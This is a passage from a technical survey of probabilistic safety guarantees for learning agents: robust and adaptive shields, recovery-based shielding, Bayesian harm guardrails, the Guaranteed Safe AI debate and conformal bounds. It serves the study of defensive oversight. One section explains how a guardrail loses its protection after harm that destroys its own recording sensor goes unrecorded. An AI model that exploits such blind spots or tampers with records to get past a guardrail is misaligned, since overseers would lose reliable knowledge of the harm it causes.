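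Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Approximately" refers to the width of the interval and "probably" to the confidence.

### Planning for the worst probabilities

An *interval Markov decision process* has an interval in place of each transition probability. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every probability distribution over next states whose probabilities lie within the intervals. A *robust Markov decision process* generalizes this by allowing sets of any shape.

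The shield's calculation treats the choice from each set as the move of an adversary. The lowest attainable risk within $n$ steps becomes

$$x_n(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, x_{n-1}(s').$$

This reduces to the earlier formula for known probabilities when every interval is a single point. If every interval runs from 0 to 1, the adversary has as much freedom as the opponent of an absolute shield.

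The worst-case gust probability can be at either end of the interval, depending on the cell. In 4A, a gust causes a collision, so the adversary chooses the highest value, 7.0%. In 3A, the move east leads to 4A in still air and to the safe cell 4B with a gust. If the counts for 3A are the same as for 4A, the adversary chooses the lowest value there, 0.2%, which gives the move east a risk of about $0.998 \cdot 0.070 \approx 7.0\%$. With the point estimates, the risk would be $0.98 \cdot 0.02 \approx 2.0\%$. If the same wind blows over both cells, the robust figure is slightly too high, because a single gust probability from the interval gives a risk of at most about 6.5%.

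### What a robust shield guarantees

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, construct a shield for such models. It keeps a *violation budget* $y$, the probability of breaking the rule that the agent may still use up, which starts at the risk threshold $\nu$. With each action, the agent also proposes a budget $v(s')$ for every state in which it might land. The shield accepts the proposal if each budget covers at least the lowest worst-case risk from that state and if

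$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, v(s') \leq y.$$

If the agent randomises between actions, the left side is an average over them. After the agent moves, the budget for the state it reached becomes the new $y$.

The paper proves that this shield is sound and optimal. *Soundness* means every policy that complies with the shield keeps its risk at or below $\nu$, whatever probabilities the adversary picks from the sets. *Optimality* means that for every policy that is safe in this sense, some compliant policy earns the same reward, or almost the same if the shield only approximates the lowest risks. The optimality proof requires that the lowest worst-case risk at the start be strictly below $\nu$.

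Optimality does not contradict the theorem by Heck and colleagues that no shield can always be both safe and fully permissive, because the shield in that theorem receives only the history and the current proposal. Here, the agent also specifies in advance how it will divide the risk. In their two-room problem, an agent that would take the harmful action only in the left room can assign a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right before the coin lands. The average is one half, which equals the threshold, so the shield accepts.

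To apply the shield to an unknown environment, engineers sample every action in every state and calculate an interval for the probability of each of the $\psi$ possible transitions. If each interval has at most a $\tau$ chance of excluding the true value, all the intervals are correct with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$. With that confidence, every compliant policy has a risk of at most $\nu$ in the real environment.

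The confidence in this guarantee applies to the data set, which engineers may collect only once, while $\nu$ applies to each run. If an interval misses the true probability, the theorem sets no limit on the risk. With 95% confidence and $\nu = 1\%$, it therefore limits the overall probability of a violation, given the randomness in both the data set and the run, only to $0.05 + 0.95 \cdot 0.01 \approx 6\%$. Lowering $\nu$ further does little to reduce this limit unless the confidence also increases.

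Higher confidence requires little extra data. One of the paper's test problems is a grid with 225 cells and five actions, which allows up to $225^2 \cdot 5 = 253{,}125$ transitions. An overall confidence of 95% then requires $\tau \approx 2 \cdot 10^{-7}$. For a transition that never occurs in $N$ samples, the upper end of the interval is $1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}$. After 300 samples this is 5.2%, compared with 1.2% if it were the only interval. Reducing it to 1% takes about 1,600 samples at 95% overall confidence and about 2,000 at 99.9%.

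No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions can occur or that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, the guarantee does not cover transitions with a probability below that minimum.

The experiments used six simulated tasks: two versions each of a media-streaming buffer, the grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, and an overall confidence of 95%. The shield for Pacman left out the coins, which can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ ways, so it needed only 4,624 states. The risk threshold was 5% in standard Pacman and 50% in a slippery version, where 10% of moves don't go as intended.

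The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the authors could construct them. With few samples, the intervals in slippery Pacman were too wide for any shield to meet the threshold. Shields based on point estimates often missed the required level at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents often earned high rewards. As samples accumulated, the robustly shielded agents earned rewards close to those of agents shielded with the exact probabilities.

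These measurements can detect large failures but not small ones. Each safety figure is an average over 15 episodes from each of three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes had no violations, they would support an upper bound of about 6.4% on the risk. One of the grid tasks has a threshold of 1%, so the assurance that it is met comes from the proof.

### Shields that learn while the agent acts

This procedure needs a simulator in which engineers can sample every action in every state. Without one, the agent has to collect the data itself, and its early mistakes have real consequences. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) studies this situation. It assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and that the probabilities do not change.

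The agent starts with an empty record. After a fixed number of episodes, 1,000 by default, the algorithm re-estimates the probabilities and recomputes the shield. By default, the shield permits an action if the agent can follow it with 100 steps whose risk of a violation is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield permits every action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

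Suppose the limit is 20% and the data place an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A robust shield blocks the action because of the upper figure. An *optimistic* one permits it because of the lower figure. (The optimistic shield of the previous section made a favourable assumption about the agent's other choices, while this one makes a favourable assumption about the environment.)

Robust shields can block an untried action because data on it are scarce, which prevents the agent from collecting more. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on a random 5% of steps and pick from all actions with equal probability, so some training steps have no protection. When the researchers confined these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had approved one route. In two of five test environments, this kept it from finding better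 routes.

The authors repeated each experiment 100 times. Their default method for estimating intervals has no PAC guarantee but needs less data than the PAC version, whose intervals sometimes remained too imprecise to be useful. The table gives the average reward of the final policy and its probability of an unsafe episode in three environments. In the first, an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft that changes altitude at random. In the second, an ant has to get past a predator, and in the third, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well.

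| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Ant | Gravity well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94; 12.9% | −10.74; 9.7% | −2.32; 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89; 8.3% | 5.27; 4.5% | 8.27; 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.72; 7.0% | 6.06; 4.0% | 12.92; 8.2% |

No update schedule was best in every environment. Frequent updates were associated with higher risk for the aircraft and the ant, but with lower risk and much lower reward near the gravity well. Recomputing the shield also takes more computation than any other part of the method, and it changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt to what is effectively a new environment. In several environments, rewards dropped after an update and then recovered.

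The aircraft's risk exceeded 5% in every row, even though the shield planned for the worst probabilities in its intervals. Brorholt and colleagues trace this to uneven data. The agent soon found an imperfect route and flew it often, which narrowed the intervals along it. Routes it had flown less had wider intervals and looked more dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route. In this environment, the shield also relied mostly on its fallback, which does not enforce the 5% limit.

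Better probabilities do not help if the shield's horizon, the number of steps ahead it covers, is too short. In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and had a 40.1% probability of disaster. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and the probability fell to zero.

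### When the safety judgement itself is learned

Other designs learn the risk of each action directly or use a statistical model of how the system moves, rather than a table of transition probabilities.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses *recovery-based shielding*. It trains one policy to earn reward and a second, the backup policy, to make violations as unlikely as possible. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent took that action and then handed control to the backup policy. If the probability is below an allowance for that step, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The allowances for all steps add up to no more than the risk threshold for the run, which prevents the accumulation of risk described in the previous section.

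RECREG has three modes, and its exact mode assumes known transition probabilities. In the model-based mode, the guarantee depends on probabilities estimated from counts. It holds with a stated confidence once the agent has tried every action in every state on the order of

$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

times. Here $H$ is the number of steps within which a danger must show itself, $\varepsilon'$ the tolerated error, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. With 100 states, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the part before the logarithm is already 100 million.

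The model-free mode has no world model and learns a *safety critic*, a function that estimates the probability of a violation for each state and action. It then compares this estimate with the allowance. The guarantee depends on the critic, which is certain to become correct only in the limit of unlimited learning, so the method cannot state a confidence level for any finite amount of data. In tests on grid worlds and other small problems, RECREG reached the required safety level in almost all cases by the end of training. It fell short mainly in larger state spaces.

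Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, apply the same idea to continuous movement. A Gaussian process predicts the next state with a margin of uncertainty, which is wide where data are scarce. The shield uses these predictions to compute a region of likely states for each of the next $N$ steps, assuming that the backup controller takes over after the proposed action. It permits the action if every region stays within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a zone that the backup controller never leaves. Engineers must supply the controller and this zone in advance. The guarantee depends on the learned uncertainty being large enough to cover the model's real errors.

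At the end of training, this shield had no safety violations in any of the ten simulated tasks, with five runs per task. Violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. On a hopping robot, the shield replaced every action, so the backup controller alone prevented violations. The theoretical bound for that task was also much weaker, at a 90% probability of a safe episode.

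A learned cost critic plays the central part in the method of Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*. It limits the expected total cost of a run, such as the number of safety breaches, instead of the probability of a disaster. The critic estimates the lowest future cost attainable after each action. If a proposed policy would exceed the cost budget $d$, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost just often enough to bring the expected cost down. Let $\Delta$ be the critic's largest error for any state and action, and let $\gamma$ be the factor by which each further step reduces the weight of a cost. If the budget is initially large enough for the critic's lowest estimate, then

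$$\text{expected cost} \leq d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is $200\Delta$. An error of 0.05 would add 10 to the limit, which equals the entire budget in four of the paper's six test tasks. Engineers cannot measure $\Delta$ from the agent's experience, because the largest error may be in a state the agent has never visited. In the four tasks with a budget of 10, costs stayed within the budget, except during the first steps of training in two of them. In the remaining two of the six tasks, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across three training runs extended above it.

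Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, replace the risk calculation with a classifier that accepts an action if enough of the most similar past cases were safe. The agent first runs without protection for 500 to 1,000 episodes to collect those cases. The shield becomes less strict when violations have recently declined. If it finds no safe alternative to a rejected action, the agent takes the original action. The authors report roughly half as many violations as with competing methods.

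### How many trials a bound needs

Testers can also bound the risk of a finished system without any model, by running it repeatedly and counting failures. Suppose that it completes $n$ independent trials without one. If its true failure probability is $q$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

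| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and returning it to 1% then takes 473 trials in total. The bound applies only to the system tested, so the count starts again if engineers change the policy or the shield. The bound does not mean that the failure probability is below it with 95% probability, since that claim needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior opinion about the system.

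For rare catastrophes, the number of tests needed soon becomes impractical. If an operator flies 1,000 deliveries a year and accepts a 1% chance of a collision per year, the risk per flight must be about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that level of risk by testing alone would take about 300,000 flights without a collision.

A world model can reduce the number of tests needed by splitting a disaster into steps. Suppose a crash requires the main sensor, the backup sensor and the emergency brake all to fail. If each part passes all 300 of its tests, engineers can conclude with 95% overall confidence that each fails at most 1.4% of the time. Multiplying the three bounds gives a crash probability of at most about 2.5 in a million after 900 tests, whereas testing the whole system would take about 1.2 million trials to establish the same bound. But the multiplication is valid only if each part's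 test results still apply after the other parts have failed. If ice can disable all three at once, the model has to record whether there is ice, and engineers have to test the parts in icy conditions.

Every figure in the table is also valid only if the trials resemble later use. Suppose that 2% of real flights take place in weather that never occurred during testing. A bound of 1% from the trials applies only to the other 98%. Without further assumptions, the drone might fail on every flight in the new weather, so the overall bound is $0.98 \cdot 0.01 + 0.02 \approx 3\%$, and more trials in the old weather cannot bring it below 2%.

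The same applies to the intervals behind a robust shield. If engineers record gusts only in summer, more data narrow the interval around the summer rate, and the shield may permit moves that are too dangerous in winter. The experiments on robust and adaptive shields do not test for this, because the data came from the same simulated environments in which the authors evaluated the agents. Engineers can widen the intervals to allow for winter, but they have to decide by how much without data from winter flights.

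## Cautious estimates of harm when several hypotheses fit the data

An interval expresses uncertainty about one number in a world model with a fixed structure, but engineers may also be unsure about the structure. Suppose a drone operator who has flown mostly in summer wants to fly on a freezing day. One hypothesis is that cold does not affect the risk of a crash. A second is that it brings stronger gusts, and a third is that it causes ice to form on the rotors. The few winter flights so far fit all three hypotheses, though not equally well, and the hypotheses imply very different risks for the next flight.

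Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose blocking an action if its probability of harm is too high under any hypothesis that remains plausible. They compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If the members vote with equal weights, the committee will be wrong whenever the correct member is in the minority. If it adopts the most alarming forecast, the true risk cannot be higher than that forecast. The method first removes members whose theories the data have made very unlikely.

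### The posterior average and the cautious set

The *prior* $P(i)$ is the weight that hypothesis $i$ has before any data arrive. The *posterior* is its weight after the observations $Z$:

$$P(i \mid Z) = \frac{P(i)\,P_i(Z)}{\sum_j P(j)\,P_j(Z)},$$

where $P_i(Z)$ is the probability of those observations under hypothesis $i$. Hypotheses that made the data probable gain weight at the expense of the others.

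Let $h_i(x)$ be the probability of harm under hypothesis $i$ if the system takes a given action in a given situation, together written $x$. The *posterior average* weights these probabilities by the posteriors:

$$\bar h(x) = \sum_i P(i \mid Z)\,h_i(x).$$

The cautious estimate instead takes the highest value of $h_i(x)$ in a *cautious set*. To form this set, the method ranks the hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest. A hypothesis belongs to the set if it holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With $i_n$ for the hypothesis at rank $n$,

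$$I_\alpha = \Bigl\{\, i_n : P(i_n \mid Z) \geq \alpha \sum_{m \leq n} P(i_m \mid Z) \Bigr\}.$$

With invented figures for the winter flight:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of a crash | Share that $\alpha$ must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold makes no difference | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 / 0.90 = 1 |
| Cold brings stronger gusts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.08 |
| Ice forms on the rotors | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 |

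The posterior average is $0.0009 + 0.004 + 0.012 \approx 0.017$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cautious set contains the first two hypotheses and the cautious estimate is 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the set also contains the ice hypothesis, and the estimate rises to 0.6. If the operator accepts a crash probability of at most 0.1, the drone may fly at $\alpha = 0.05$ but not at $\alpha = 0.01$, even though the data, the hypotheses and the limit are the same.

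### What the propositions guarantee

The paper's Proposition 4.5 connects $\alpha$ to a level of confidence. It assumes that the hypotheses can be listed, that the true one, $i^*$, is on the list, and that its prior weight is above zero. The observations need not be independent of each other, so the system's own actions may influence what it observes later. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

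$$h_{i^*}(x) \leq \max_{i \in I_\alpha} h_i(x)$$

at every moment and for every $x$. In words, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm.

The proof tracks the posterior of the true hypothesis. Unlucky data can lower it, but its reciprocal does not increase on average from one observation to the next. By a standard inequality, the chance that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is therefore at most $\delta$. If the posterior stays above that level, it also stays above $\alpha$, so the true hypothesis remains in the cautious set and the maximum over that set is at least the true value.

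If the true hypothesis for the winter flight had a prior of 0.2, the confidence is at least $1 - \alpha/0.2$, which is 75% for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 95% for $\alpha = 0.01$. If ice is the real danger, its posterior has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, a tenth of its prior, and the chance of data ever being that misleading is at most 10%. The guarantee at $\alpha = 0.05$ allows for ice being wrongly dropped from the set in this way, while $\alpha = 0.01$ keeps it in. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the operator has to assume a minimum prior for the true one to calculate this confidence.

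Proposition 3.3 covers the easier case in which the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also requires that no two hypotheses imply the same distribution and, again, that the truth has positive prior weight. Let $\tilde\imath$ be the hypothesis with the largest product $P(i \mid Z)\,h_i(x)$. Then, with probability one, there is a number of observations $N$ after which

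$$h_{i^*}(x) \leq h_{\tilde\imath}(x).$$

With enough data, the true hypothesis has the highest posterior. Any hypothesis with a higher product of posterior and probability of harm must therefore have at least as high a probability of harm as the true one.

For the winter flight, the products are 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.012, so the method selects ice and gives an estimate of 0.6. But the proposition does not show how to calculate $N$, and before $N$ the estimate can be too low. If the crash probability under ice were 0.1 instead of 0.6, its product would be 0.002. The method would then select gusts and give an estimate of 0.05, even if the ice hypothesis were true.

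Both propositions fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a list of only two coins, biased equally in opposite directions. The posterior never settles, and the probability assigned to each biased coin repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1. A longer list is more likely to include the true hypothesis, but it leaves less prior weight for each one. To keep the same confidence, the operator must lower $\alpha$, which lets less plausible hypotheses block actions.

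### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has a visible list of ten features, coded as zeros and ones. A hidden list of the same kind determines which features count toward the reward, and an action's average reward is the number of those features it has. Random noise raises or lowers each actual reward. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best action, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

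There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists. The agent starts each episode with equal weight on all of them and updates the weights after every reward. It chooses at random, with a preference for actions that it expects to pay more. A guardrail removes every action whose estimated probability of an explosion exceeds a limit. The episode ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the game explodes or the guardrail blocks everything. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes:

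| Guardrail | Estimate it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | the true probability of an explosion | almost no explosions at strict limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Posterior average | the average over all 1,024 lists | no explosions at strict limits, frequent ones at looser limits |
| Proposition 4.5 | the maximum over the cautious set | many explosions with $\alpha$ near 1, almost every action blocked with $\alpha$ near 0 |
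| Proposition 3.3 | the list with the largest product | about as restrictive as Proposition 4.5 with a small $\alpha$ |

The cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1 because individually acceptable risks add up over 25 steps. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, the cautious guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The game does not satisfy the assumptions of Proposition 3.3, because the agent's choices change as it learns and different hidden lists can produce the same rewards.

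A second analysis measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability. For large $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the proposition guarantees, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. Among actions with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually produced an underestimate. A designer who checked only the overall rate would miss these underestimates, which are the errors that matter most. One likely reason for them is that an action is this dangerous only if its average reward is close to the threshold, and most of the 1,024 lists predict a lower reward.

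The guarantee is almost unusable in this game. Each list has a prior of about 0.001, so Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing for any $\alpha$ above that value. A confidence of 95% requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, but small values of $\alpha$ made the guardrail block nearly everything. This happened even though the conditions were favourable. The researchers drew the hidden list from the agent's own prior, so the truth was always among the hypotheses, and there were only 1,024 of them, few enough for a program to check one by one.

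Outside such a game, a learned model would have to approximate the posteriors, and a search would have to find the cautious hypotheses while the system runs. The authors say that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posteriors alone. They list both tasks as open problems, along with limiting excessive caution and correcting for errors in the approximation. To limit excessive caution, they suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

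### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The proposal belongs to a broader programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a *verifier*, which uses the world model to check the system against the specification. They use "safety specification" more broadly than work on shielding does, to mean any important requirement on the system's behaviour.

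The world model should include every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can occur. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally decided through collective deliberation. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases. An absolute shield fits this description, with a single world model and a proof as its guarantee. In the Bayesian proposal, the weighted hypotheses form the world model, and the verifier's test uses the cautious estimate.

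Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. They note that testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. A sound theory can add a lot to experience, but bridge engineers could draw on the physics of loads and materials, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people respond to an AI system's outputs.

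Critics focus on the world model. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort identifying specific threats. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and doubts it will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In one of his examples, the Perseverance Mars lander, the guarantee covered the internal design of the onboard software but not the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer.

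*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group behind the framework, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model. But a model can be true without being exact. For example, if it implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, engineers can rely on that limit without predicting the temperature. The post also proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup when they diverge. To answer the objection that guarantees will cover only short periods, it describes a design similar to recovery-based shielding, in which the verifier looks only a few steps ahead and checks that a backup controller could still restore safety.

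The dispute is then about whether anyone can build such a model for settings that matter. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that models can be both sound and informative enough to be useful. They welcome monitoring but consider it pointless for anyone who believes they already have a guarantee. That objection is too strong, since a monitor can check the assumptions behind a guarantee, although this helps only if it detects a false assumption before the damage occurs. Someone also asks in the comments how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would need. A model that allowed every possible human reaction would be sound, but the verifier might then have to reject almost everything.

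*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that a program can verify. The agent would improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version for the verifier. Earlier work has measured the error introduced by this kind of simplification, but the combined system is still a research goal.

A Bayesian guardrail needs only one of its many hypotheses to be correct, which is a weaker requirement than having a single correct model. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies in a different form, because someone has to show that the hypotheses include the correct one and that its prior weight is large enough for a usable $\alpha$.

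### Comparing release with withholding

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The design centres on the Predictor, a model that developers train to approximate the posterior probabilities of statements. Training must not reward predictions for what happens after their release, so it gives the Predictor no direct incentive to steer events. Separate software pursues any goals and decides which outputs to release. The design is part of the Scientist AI project.

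Before releasing a prediction, the software asks the Predictor for two probabilities of a specified harm $H$: one if it releases the prediction and one if it withholds it. It compares them in log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}).$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, given the context. If $\Delta$ reaches a fixed limit, the software withholds the prediction. If the proposed output is an action by another AI system, the software replaces it with a fallback action.

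Log-odds measure small risks in roughly proportional terms:

| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.41 |

With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail blocks the first two releases and allows the third, although the third adds ten percentage points of risk. The δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with that of the safest alternative, has a similar weakness when every option is dangerous.

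This guardrail uses posterior averages for both probabilities instead of the cautious maximum of the 2024 proposal, so an unlikely but alarming hypothesis counts only in proportion to its weight. Such a hypothesis can still be decisive when the risk of withholding is very low. If grounding the drone in the winter example left a 0.1% risk of harm, the average risk of 1.7% for flying would give a $\Delta$ of about 2.8, above a limit of 0.5.

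Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice, because nothing happens when the system stays silent. They write that the threshold needs a separate analysis where silence carries risk. The formula does count harm caused by silence, provided that $H$ includes it and the estimates are right. For example, a storm warning that makes a crash less likely has a negative $\Delta$, so the system issues it. But engineers usually set the limit low to allow for errors in the estimates, which is cautious only if unnecessary silence does little harm. The comparison also does not limit the total risk. If silence leads to harm 40% of the time, a system whose outputs lead to harm about as often can still pass the test.

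Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a Predictor that estimates whether a proposed software patch will repair a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The surrounding software can then permit the patch, require further checks or human approval, or withhold it and use a safer fallback. Because withholding the patch leaves the original vulnerability open to attackers, a guardrail needs to assess the harm from withholding it as well as the harm from installing it.

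In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) examine the harm of withholding advice in a game between a defender and an attacker. Both players can read an AI system's advice, and neither has enough computing power to find the best strategy unaided. The authors prove that advice which always lets the defender find her best strategy also lets the attacker find his. In almost all games of this type, he can derive his strategy from hers by solving a set of linear equations. If the system gives no advice, it avoids helping the attacker but also leaves the defender without help.

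In a second model, where the players lack information instead of computing power, there are some games in which partial disclosure, rather than silence, gives the defender the most help possible without helping the attacker. Both models assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, so the results establish that silence can deprive the defender of help, but not how much help is lost in practice.

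The Scientist AI paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose errors let serious harm past the guardrail. The bound is $C \cdot R$, where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar training error, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share. Neither number can be calculated directly, but the authors expect $R$ to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot causes severe harm only if the guardrail errs on 100 turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20000}$.

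The theorem does not assume independence, and the illustration is of little use for understanding real Predictors, because a model that misjudges one kind of message will probably misjudge it with every user. The theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior given the training data, but the authors leave open whether those data are enough to recognise a hazard. They must also assume, or check separately, that many acceptable releases do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

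### Harm that leaves no record

All these estimates depend on data about harm, and a system can cause harm that its records miss. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare two hypotheses that differ only in whether the harm variable means harm that occurs or harm that the recording process reports. As long as that process works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so collecting more data doesn't change their relative weights.

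For example, suppose a drone detects collisions with an impact sensor, and a proposed manoeuvre could cause a crash that destroys the sensor. The probability of a crash is 0.6, but the probability of a recorded crash is 0.01. One hypothesis, with a weight of 0.1, counts every crash as harm, and the other, with a weight of 0.9, counts only recorded crashes. The posterior average probability of harm is then 0.069, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1 permits the manoeuvre. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the cautious set contains both hypotheses, so the cautious estimate is 0.6 and the guardrail blocks the manoeuvre.

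This protection can disappear after one unrecorded crash. The probability that no crash would be recorded was 0.4 under the first hypothesis and 0.99 under the second, so the weight of the first falls from 0.1 to about 0.043. That is below $\alpha$, so the guardrail would permit the same manoeuvre next time. Proposition 4.5 does not prevent this, because it protects the hypothesis that generates the data, and when the sensor is faulty, that hypothesis describes recorded harm rather than actual harm.

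The proposed remedy is to prevent the first failure. If interference with the recording process is itself harmful under the correct hypothesis, a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ will probably still include that hypothesis in its cautious set and can block the interference. The remedy works only until the first failure, and it requires someone to include tampering in the definition of harm.

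The Scientist AI design addresses a related problem in written sources. If an operator reported a safe flight, it would record only that the operator made the claim, and leave open whether the flight was safe. But the design treats direct measurements as facts, so a broken impact sensor could still mislead it.

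## Conformal bounds and what they promise a decision-maker

The Bayesian guarantees fail if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. *Conformal prediction* needs no list of hypotheses and works with any prediction model, however poor. It measures the model's errors on past cases with known answers and uses them to put a margin around the next prediction. But it requires the next case to resemble the past ones, and its guarantee holds only on average, so errors can still be frequent in the most dangerous cases.

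### Building a bound from past errors

Sun (2022), in *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, describes the standard version, *split conformal prediction*. Engineers train the model on one part of their data and hold back the rest as calibration cases. Suppose a model estimates from a camera image how far a drone is from the nearest obstacle, and engineers have 99 calibration images with measured distances. They then take these steps:

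1. Compute the model's error on each calibration image, here the gap in metres between the estimated and the measured distance.
2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th, say 1.8 metres.
4. For each new image, output every distance whose error would be at most 1.8 metres. An estimate of 10 metres gives an interval from 8.2 to 11.8.

The interval contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90%. To see why, add the new image's error to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true distance if that rank is 90 or lower. For $n$ calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, engineers take the error with rank

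$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If no two errors are equal, the probability of containing the true answer, or *coverage*, lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. A bad model has large errors and therefore gets wide intervals, but the coverage is the same. For a model that assigns labels, the error is a score for how badly a label fits the input, and the output is a set of labels.

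If $k$ is larger than $n$, the method has to output every possible answer. To avoid this, 99% coverage needs at least 99 calibration cases, and 99.9% needs at least 999.

The proof assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition. If the 99 old cases are summer flights and the new one is a winter flight, the assumption fails because the winter flight always comes last.

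The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A different set of 99 images would give a different margin. If the cases are independent, the coverage of any one margin typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. A conformal guarantee combines the confidence in the data set and the risk per run in one number, while the guarantee for robust shields gives them separately.

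### Average cases, kinds of case and selected cases

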